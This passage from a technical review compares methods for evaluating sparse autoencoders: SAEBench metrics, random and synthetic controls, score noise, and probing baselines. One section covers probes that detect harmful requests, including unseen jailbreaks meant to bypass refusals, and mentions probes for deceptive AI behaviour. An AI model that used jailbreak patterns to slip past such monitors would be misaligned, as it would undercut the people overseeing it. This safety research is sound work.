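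(overlap of the latent's direction with the probe) × (difference in the latent's average strength between men and women)

and set the top latents to zero. Finally, they test the classifier on biographies that include women and men in both professions:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removing latents raises a biased classifier's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74, and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.92, the score is 0.12/0.30 = 0.40. In Chanin's tests, the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.17 with 10 latents removed and 0.35 with 500, so even removing 500 latents recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to bias.

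Few datasets have two sets of labels that can be paired in this way, so the team designed TPP for ordinary classification data. They train a separate probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. They then remove the latents most relevant to one class and measure

TPP = average loss of accuracy for the targeted class − average loss for the other classes

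If removing the "dentist" latents costs the dentist probe 25 percentage points and the others 3 on average, dentists contribute 0.22 to the score.

An early version of both metrics used a language model to discard latents that seemed unrelated to the concept. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, so SAEBench leaves it out. This makes the metrics fast, but no one checks whether a person would recognise the removed latents as about gender or dentistry.

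### Which designs did best

Reconstruction was not a good guide to how SAE designs performed on SAEBench's other metrics. For SAEs with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth on that metric, but they had the best scores for absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and the best or nearly the best for sparse probing. These results are for SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 between about 40 and 200. Matryoshka's lead over other designs on SCR and absorption was 30 to 40 percent.

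Other pairs of designs also ranked differently depending on the metric. P-anneal SAEs consistently did better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on loss recovered. More generally, the team often struggled to distinguish TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs on metrics other than reconstruction. Researchers had designed these five mainly to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and much of that work made little measurable difference to the other properties in the suite.

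Reconstruction still helped identify the weakest design. ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered, and they also scored worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, they had the best sparse probing scores when k was 1.

The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than a count of five wins out of eight suggests. SCR and TPP are not independent evidence, because they share datasets and rank latents in similar ways. Chanin also advises against using either to evaluate SAEs. Another metric measures absorption, the fault that Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce. Finally, most of the labelled tasks concern broad, common concepts such as gender, profession and language. The smallest nested group is likely to keep these, so the results are weaker evidence about rare concepts.

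The advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200 and was smaller in smaller dictionaries. On Pythia 160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage in SCR. The team suggests that such a small model may not represent professions and similar concepts well enough for the test to work.

In the beta version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. In the second version, after the team improved how they trained ReLU SAEs, these had the most absorption of any design, according to the project's web page, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The team believes that a large number of dead latents caused the earlier result. A comparison between designs can therefore depend on how carefully each one was trained.

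### The effects of size and sparsity

Larger dictionaries improved some scores and worsened others. As the number of latents increased from 4,000 to 65,000, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose for every design. Absorption worsened for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. In Gemma Scope SAEs, with up to a million latents, reconstruction and descriptions also improved with size, while absorption, SCR and TPP worsened.

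Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs split concepts across more latents, so removing 20 latents removes less of the concept. To test whether scores fall simply because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, they removed between 5 and 500 latents, and scores still fell with size for most designs. ReLU SAEs scored far lower than Matryoshka SAEs but also improved with size, so nesting is not the only thing that can prevent the decline.

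All the SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest ones might have finished further from their best performance. When the team evaluated TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents during training, most of the improvement on many metrics came in the first 50 million of the 500 million tokens. They did not rule out that larger SAEs need more tokens.

The best L0 also depended on the task. Low values often improved automated interpretability scores, while high values improved reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores and reduced absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores were sometimes best at values in between. The team recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They were surprised that TPP and RAVEL scores were best at values above 400, well outside the usual range, and that SCR scores were not, even though SCR is closely related to TPP. A low L0 can cause concepts to mix, which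 may be one reason TPP and RAVEL scores were better at high values.

### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues argue that any way of combining the metrics into a single score for ranking SAEs would be arbitrary. Someone who needs to replace a model's activations with little damage would choose BatchTopK over Matryoshka, while someone who wants one reliable latent for a common concept would probably choose Matryoshka. The weights in an average would determine which of the two ranked higher, but the score alone wouldn't show this.

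The metrics also differ in scale and noise. A difference of 0.05 might be large for sparse probing, where most SAEs score about the same, and trivial for a metric with a wider spread. SAEBench therefore recommends reporting each metric separately, comparing designs at several values of L0, and looking at whole curves, since one good result may just reflect a favourable L0.

Even with separate scores, SAEBench's coverage is incomplete. Its labelled tasks test a small fraction of any SAE's latents, and the team acknowledges that all of the metrics may miss what a researcher learns by studying latents closely by hand.

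### CE-Bench and later use

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, tried to measure interpretability without asking a language model to judge it, because those judgements can vary between runs and may be biased. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, where both stories in a pair are about the same subject but differ in perspective or context.

For each pair, they average every latent's strength over each story. The contrastive score is the largest difference between the two stories in any one latent, after rescaling. The independence score is the largest difference in any one latent between this pair and the average pair. The final score is

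contrastive score + independence score − 0.25 × sparsity

where the last term lowers the score of SAEs with more active latents. On 48 SAEs, CE-Bench put pairs of SAEs in the same order as SAEBench's automated interpretability score 77 percent of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.71.

The agreement is less impressive than it appears. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best match with SAEBench, and without the sparsity term the rank correlation was 0.55. They also left out Matryoshka SAEs, for which they had no SAEBench scores. Because each part of the score uses only the most responsive latent, an SAE could score well with a few sharp latents and thousands of meaningless ones. CE-Bench can substitute for automated interpretability and takes fewer resources, but matching an existing proxy metric does not show that either measures understanding.

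Researchers have begun to use SAEBench to study language models as well as to compare SAEs. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses sparse probing, SCR and TPP to study how training on model-generated text affects language models. Karvonen and colleagues, however, designed most of the metrics to compare SAEs on the same language model, and warn that scores from different models may not be comparable. For instance, if a probe starts with lower accuracy on one model, removing latents has a different effect on its score.

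After publication, SAEBench gained another version of sparse probing, called sae-probes, which draws on work by Kantamneni and colleagues. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and adds an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights. It chooses the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, testing each option on parts of the training data held back from fitting. The result therefore depends less on a few datasets and on one fixed setting for the classifier. On the Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested, the new version gave an accuracy of 0.76 with one latent and 0.80 with five, a gain of 4 percentage points, compared with 13 on the original tasks.

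## Random controls, synthetic data and the reliability of the benchmarks

A high score on one of SAEBench's metrics is evidence that an SAE is good only if a worse SAE would have scored lower. Researchers have checked this with random controls, in which the language model or part of the SAE is random, and with synthetic data, where they know which features the SAE should find. Several metrics failed these checks. The experiments also provide some evidence about SAEs themselves, but it is less direct than the headline figures make it seem.

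### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions of each. The first was the model before training. The other two replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, one throughout the model and the other everywhere except in the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors at the input and back into tokens at the output.

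They also built a control that should score badly, running the trained model but replacing each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The word "papers", for example, produced a different input vector at each occurrence, so no latent could learn to recognise it.

The team used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and 64 latents for every activation dimension. They ran automated interpretability on 100 latents from each SAE, with Llama 3.1 70B judging whether marked tokens in a passage activated the latent. The score was the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

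In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest models. Explained variance was also more similar between trained and random models than between either and the noise control. Training on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results in the two models tested.

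Examples of the latents help to explain the result. In a model with entirely random weights, a latent in layer 20 fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In a model before training, a latent in layer 12 fired on "trainers", whether the word meant people or shoes. A random network still starts from the same vector each time a token appears, and its layers needn't erase the differences between tokens. If the input vectors x are sparse sums of directions, multiplying them by any weight matrix W produces sparse sums of other directions:

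x = Dz + noise

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Here D holds the directions and z holds their strengths, most of which are zero. The same z describes both the input and output vectors, so an SAE can find in the output any sparse structure from the input. In toy experiments, random two-layer networks also seemed to add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

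Latents that respond to a single token are easy to describe, and they count as much towards an average score as latents for abstract ideas. To tell the two apart, the team measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens in the passages that activated it most. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and showed no such increase. Some latents in trained models fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, so the SAEs had found something in those models that the average score did not reflect.

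Earlier experiments had found differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores distinguished the two in a one-layer model, which fits the clearer gap in small Pythia models. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more of a chess board's state from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that concepts in text, unlike those in board games, are often rare, so sparse structure in the input tends to correspond to meaning.

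This is a reasonable explanation of why random models do well on text. It also suggests that a metric is more likely to separate trained from random models if it tests for properties that a model has to compute. For example, a model has to compute where the pieces are from a list of moves, whereas it can recognise "Stark" from the input alone.

The paper first appeared under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The newer title is more accurate, because a latent for "Stark" correctly describes information in the random model's activations. The experiment shows that a good average score is no evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs miss such computation in trained models. They tested only one family of models and used only one model to write the descriptions.

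### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on data that follow the superposition equation exactly. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with the correct number of latents and L0.

In the first version of the test, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

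In the second version, the most common features appeared in about 6 percent of inputs and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. The SAEs explained this much variance while missing most features largely because the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all firings and a similar share of the variance. An SAE can therefore score well by learning those and approximating the rest.

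Frequency can't explain the results of the first version, where all the features were equally common. In that version, 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap so much that a wrong dictionary can still reconstruct the data fairly well. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data contained enough information to find the correct dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions, whereas BatchTopK and JumpReLU can use more latents on some inputs than on others.

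TopK's advantage may be specific to this kind of synthetic data. On real activations, random controls came at least as close to matching TopK SAEs as they did to matching other designs.

### Freezing part of the SAE

For real activations, the same team built control SAEs with restricted training. One control fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains the encoder. Another fixes the encoder's directions and trains the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fire. The "soft-frozen" control trains both the encoder and the decoder, but keeps each decoder direction's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

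According to the abstract, these controls match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The causal editing scores are from RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others. But the figures come from more than one control. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. It includes two stricter versions of the soft-frozen control.

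| What training could change | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder within 0.8 of its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder within 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Decoder within 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Encoder only (decoder fixed) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Decoder and thresholds (encoder directions fixed) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

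No single control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen control matches it on causal editing but not on sparse probing. The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from another version of the fixed decoder, whose random directions had the same covariance as real activations. That version scored only 0.55 on causal editing and explained 57 percent of the variance.

Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs also did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Because each SAE had only three training runs, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well.

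Another reason some of the ties are uninformative is that half of the RAVEL score is for leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit with no effect would score 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the controls between about 0.48 and 0.52. These scores are consistent with neither kind of SAE being able to change many facts at those layers.

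### Controls that still train the encoder

Freezing the decoder is a poor test of sparse probing and automated interpretability, because both depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. Sparse probing accuracy with five latents was 0.857, compared with 0.858 for the original SAE, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. The RAVEL score, however, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

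A control with a random decoder can therefore score well on these metrics if its encoder has learned to detect concepts. Korznikov and colleagues found that the best-scoring latents in their controls included one for "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". In the soft-frozen control, the latent's decoder direction may be mostly random, but training determined when it fires.

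The control with fixed encoder directions is more relevant here, and it did worse. With one latent, its probing accuracy was 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 that SAEBench found for single entries of the residual stream. With five latents, its accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. Only about 30 percent of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. But that is enough for a researcher to find some convincing latents in an SAE whose encoder directions are random.

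### How much the soft-frozen control can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction d that has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 to its random start r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u can be any unit vector at right angles to r. The factor is 0.6 because the squares of the two parts must add up to one. Training can therefore choose 36 percent of the direction's squared length freely.

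Suppose the model has a feature f at right angles to r. Setting u = f gives the latent a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, almost 30 times the typical similarity of about 0.02 between two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. A latent that starts closer to f can end up slightly closer. The nearest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.09 to f, and rotating it as far as the constraint allows would raise this to about 0.67.

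Korznikov and colleagues instead estimate that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any of the starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that the control must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. Their calculation rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but not the partial alignment in the example, which could be enough to edit a fact using many latents at once.

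The stricter versions of the control better support their view. With a limit of 0.95, the free part shrinks to 0.31, but causal editing still scores 0.68. Fixing the decoder completely lowers that score to 0.56 and cuts explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43. Small learned changes to the directions therefore greatly affect both measures, so the control's success can't come from random directions alone. Sparse probing with one latent shows no such drop, as expected, since it doesn't use the decoder.

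The team suspects that ordinary SAEs also learn mostly through small adjustments, which it calls lazy training. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, when most decoder directions were still close to where they started, and it ended at 0.86. But experiments that retrain SAEs with different seeds suggest that the directions move much further later in training. If two latents from different runs each moved as far as possible towards the same feature while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their own random starts, their similarity to each other would be only about 0.36. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, matched between 30 and 75 percent of latents across seeds at a threshold of 0.7. Those SAEs came from other models, but small adjustments to random starts would be unlikely to produce so many matches.

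The frozen controls are still useful because they show that a researcher can restrict an SAE severely and lose little on three popular metrics. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls alongside any new design and examining the gap on each metric separately. They describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### A larger artificial benchmark

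Korznikov and colleagues used independent artificial features, but real features probably occur together in complicated ways. *SynthSAEBench* adds such relationships. Its standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the most common features fire on up to 40 percent of inputs. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child feature can fire only when its parent does, and two children of the same parent never fire together. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be children of "animal".

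To generate an activation, the program draws a random number for each feature, with mild correlations between features, and turns on the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. It then turns off every child whose parent is off, keeps at most one child per parent, and gives each remaining feature a strength. The activation is the sum of the remaining features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset. On average, 34 features are on at a time.

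Researchers train SAEs on these data with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than there are true features too. For their first score, they pair latents with features one-to-one and average the cosine similarities. For their second, they treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its direction and average the F1 scores.

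Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. An SAE's encoder could in principle match the probes, because each latent, like a linear probe, tests whether a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold. The gap must therefore come from what SAE training finds without labels, not from a limit on what the encoder can compute.

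Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance on the benchmark but scored poorly at finding features. An SAE of this kind picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the other designs explained less variance, while matching pursuit explained more and its feature scores got worse. They interpret this as overfitting, in which the SAE uses accidental overlaps between features to reduce its error.

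Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, so a design that fails on artificial data built this way is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument holds only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are correlated, so they can't set these values realistically.

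Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data set is considerably harder than the one in *SynthSAEBench*, because other active features interfere more when a latent reads one feature. This interference is typically about 0.4 times the strength of the feature being read, compared with about 0.2 times in *SynthSAEBench*. The figure of 7 to 9 percent comes from the harder data set and is not an estimate for language models.

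The two teams also disagree about which designs work best. When Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on *SynthSAEBench* data, TopK was best again. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and they score pairs of latents and features rather than averaging over all the features. Training settings may differ too. Until someone reconciles the results, it is unclear from synthetic data which design is best.

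The results on synthetic data weaken one defence of SAEs, that they fail on language models because the models' features are not single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that current SAEs struggle even when the features are single directions, and conclude that "the bottleneck is in the SAE architectures and training dynamics themselves". Their data support the first point better than the second, because a real model could also have features that no SAE of this kind can represent, however well trained.

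### Noise in the scores

In his 2026 audit of SAEBench, Chanin examined whether six of its metrics, including the newer sae-probes, correctly identify the better of two SAEs. He tested how much scores vary by chance, whether they can distinguish between SAEs during training, and whether they agree with the ground truth on synthetic data.

To measure chance variation, he ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed for the evaluation. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two SAEs with one score each must differ by at least

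2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

for the difference to be significant at the 95 percent level. The factor 2.78 allows for having estimated s from only five runs. The threshold was 0.004 for sae-probes with one latent and 0.035 for the original sparse probing metric with one latent. TPP was much noisier. With 50 latents removed, the threshold was 0.083, almost as large as the score itself, which was 0.094.

Korznikov and colleagues found a sparse probing gap of 0.03 between a trained SAE and a partly random one, which is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable for single runs. Averaging over three training runs helps, but the metric is too noisy for such a gap to show either that the SAEs are equally good or that one is better.

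### Separating similar SAEs

Researchers usually compare small changes to a design, so Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels. He trained each with three seeds and scored it at ten points during training. For every metric, he calculated how much of the variation came from the design and how much from the seed or the point in training.

SAEBench reports most metrics at several settings, such as SCR with 10, 50 or 500 latents removed, which makes 34 scores. Only seven separated the designs by more than chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. On SCR with 10 latents, each of the three seeds gave a different winner, so a researcher who trained each design only once would have picked a winner that depended largely on the seed.

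The count is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much the four SAEs differed in quality, and a metric that showed no difference may have been correct. But the metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. The average rank correlation between metrics was only 0.08 for the similar SAEs, compared with 0.44 for a set in which Chanin deliberately included very different designs.

He also tracked that more varied set of SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. With 10 latents removed, the standard setting for SCR, SCR scores also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs but not for the two Matryoshka SAEs.

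Chanin treats such declines as a clear sign of a faulty metric. That is probably right for SCR and TPP, but it isn't a safe general rule, because absorption can get worse with longer training. Some aspects of an SAE may really deteriorate while its reconstruction improves. The stronger evidence against SCR and TPP comes from data with known features.

### Scoring a perfect SAE

For this test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* data, using five designs at seven values of L0. He then built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. One probing task is to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, and others involve combinations of features. He also made an "oracle", an SAE with the true directions of the first 4,096 features and their exact strengths on every input.

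Sparse probing scores tracked how closely the latents matched the true directions reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 when the probes used 16 latents and the tasks combined features inside and outside the SAE's range. The scores were less useful near their maximum. On tasks about single features, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true features varied from 0.56 to 0.79.

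TPP at its standard setting had a correlation of about zero with this measure of similarity, and a correlation of −0.69 with how accurately the latents fired. It also tracked quality better on features the SAE lacked the capacity to learn than on those it should have learned. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to mixing between these two groups of features.

SCR looked better with 10 latents removed, when its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with SAE quality. But the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin changed details of the artificial data, such as how often features fired, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. On the standard data with 500 latents removed, it was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

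One possible explanation is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents. In the oracle, each unwanted concept corresponds to one or two latents, so removing ten also deletes eight or nine other features, some of which the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents loses fewer other features. If this is right, SCR penalises the SAEs that isolate concepts best, although it is meant to reward them.

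Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. His case is strong for the settings he tested, because both metrics failed in several unrelated ways. However, the correlations with true features come from one family of artificial data. He could not test automated interpretability or RAVEL on those data, because automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model. Sae-probes was the most reliable metric overall. He attributes this to its larger set of tasks and its more careful fitting of classifiers.

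### What the failures imply

When a control matches a trained SAE on some metric, the SAE's score is not evidence that training found the model's features, but it isn't evidence that training failed either.

A high automated interpretability score still means that a description predicts when a latent fires, so it supports the claim that people can understand latents. But latents from a random model can score well too, so a high score is little evidence that latents correspond to something the model learned. This also weakens the support that early papers drew from latents scoring higher than neurons.

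Without SCR and TPP, the benchmark case for Matryoshka SAEs depends more on RAVEL, which did comparatively well in the audit, and on sparse probing, which the artificial tasks support to some extent.

The two experiments on synthetic data give the most direct evidence about SAEs themselves, and they extend the small examples of absorption and hedging to thousands of features. Their results range from almost complete failure to an F1 of 0.88, depending on the data and the design. Neither experiment shows where SAEs trained on a language model would fall in that range.

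Trained SAEs beat a control that learns almost nothing. Chanin gave an SAE random weights throughout and adjusted only its threshold, so that about as many latents fired as in a trained Gemma Scope SAE. The random SAE scored lower than the trained one on all six metrics. RAVEL fell from 0.70 for the trained SAE to 0.29 for the random one, and SCR fell from 0.21 to zero. Automated interpretability fell from 0.79 to 0.69, roughly what a judge would get by always answering that the latent doesn't fire. Sparse probing with five latents fell from 0.86 to 0.74, still far above the 0.50 expected from guessing, so a researcher who saw only that score might think the random SAE had learned something.

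## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, but someone with a practical task needs to know whether an SAE works better than the simplest alternative. In informal research notes from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argue that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already let researchers do something new. They looked for tasks that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs with well-built baselines. Other teams ran similar trials between 2024 and 2026, and SAEs usually performed worse than the baselines.

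### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled the 113 datasets that SAEBench later adopted for its sae-probes metric. Each dataset labels texts with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The team ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and trained classifiers on the activations at the last token, then repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

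The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, which the team selected using the same method as SAEBench's sparse probing. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

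The team expected SAE probes to do worse than probes on raw activations when data were plentiful, because the encoder computes the latents from the activations and can't add information. They therefore looked for conditions in which a probe on thousands of raw activation values might learn the wrong thing and a short list of meaningful latents might help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, flipped up to half the labels, and tested probes on texts unlike the training data.

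To decide whether SAEs helped, the team used a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, an imaginary practitioner tries every available method, picks the one with the best AUC on validation data, and reports its AUC on separate test data. The team ran this procedure with the baselines alone and again with SAE probes added. In an invented example, logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. The practitioner picks the SAE probe and reports a test AUC 0.02 lower than logistic regression would have given.

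If the practitioner picked the winner by test score instead, adding a method could never lower the result, and a useless one would look helpful whenever it won by luck. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, lead researchers Subhash and Josh say they nearly made this mistake. SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets until the researchers began choosing methods by validation score.

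With 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. With scarce data or unbalanced classes, the practitioner picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average test AUC did not improve.

Validation scores are unreliable when the validation labels are wrong or the test texts differ from the training texts. In these cases, the team compared ordinary logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. The SAE probe did no better when labels were wrong, and it often did worse on eight datasets with altered test texts. One latent, with the automated description "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the sentences into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase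 at all.

The design's main weakness is that it uses the same layer for every dataset, the one where the baselines did best. A commenter on the researchers' post pointed out that a model might represent a concept with a few features at another layer. At the chosen layer, a handful of latents would then fail, while a linear probe could still combine many weakly related features. A reply accepted the point in principle but doubted it would matter much. Better SAEs might also have changed the result, but the team tested eight designs from the previous two years and found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend.

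### A stronger baseline for whole texts

In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed linear probes at detecting biology-related misuse. They took each latent's maximum strength over the tokens in a prompt, so their classifier could use evidence from anywhere in the text. They computed the baseline the same way, from the maximum of each entry of the raw activation vector.

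Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. With maximums over the whole text, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6 percent. But taking the maximum of each raw entry is a weak way to summarise a text, since single entries mix many features. The team therefore built a baseline that learns where to look:

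score = w₁(x₁·v) + w₂(x₂·v) + … + wₜ(xₜ·v)

Each x is the activation vector at one token, and v is a learned direction for the concept. The weights w add up to one, and a token's weight is larger when its activation lies further along a second learned direction. After the team added this baseline and let the practitioner choose between last-token and whole-text versions of both methods, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7 percent.

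The drop from 19.6 to 8.7 percent is only six or seven of the 60 datasets, so the exact figures are rough. But the researchers, who say they had wanted SAEs to do better, report that throughout the project, promising SAE results disappeared once they worked hard on the baseline.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues chose a task with a direct safety use, detecting when a user asks a chat model for help with something harmful. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are text added to bypass the model's refusals, and some harmless prompts contained alarming wording. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks that did not appear in training.

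The team predicted that SAE probes would work well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse and did not separate even the training prompts well.

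Probes using five or more latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training prompts and classify similar ones. But on the unfamiliar prompts, these probes were clearly worse than the linear probe, though the team had predicted the opposite.

One possible cause was that the SAEs' training data had not included the model's side of conversations. Smith and colleagues continued training the SAEs on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data took more compute and worked no better.

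They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. For the original SAE, switching from raw activations to reconstructions lowered AUC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had evidently lost some information that still identifies harmful prompts when their style changes. A researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed almost all of this loss.

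The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best have tied with it, and the experiment could count against SAEs but hardly in their favour. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple features, or that it does but the SAE has missed or distorted some of them. The latents might also represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. The researchers suspect a mixture of these causes and say that the data can't separate them. They also report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

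### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested SAEs on detecting concepts and on steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept. They used two layers in each of two chat-tuned Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automated descriptions of SAE latents. Each concept was the description of a latent, so there was always a candidate latent to test.

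The other methods needed examples. The team assembled 144 short texts per concept, half of which expressed it, mostly with the help of GPT-4o-mini and at a cost of under a cent. The simplest method, difference-in-means, turns these into a direction:

w = average activation over texts with the concept − average activation over texts without it

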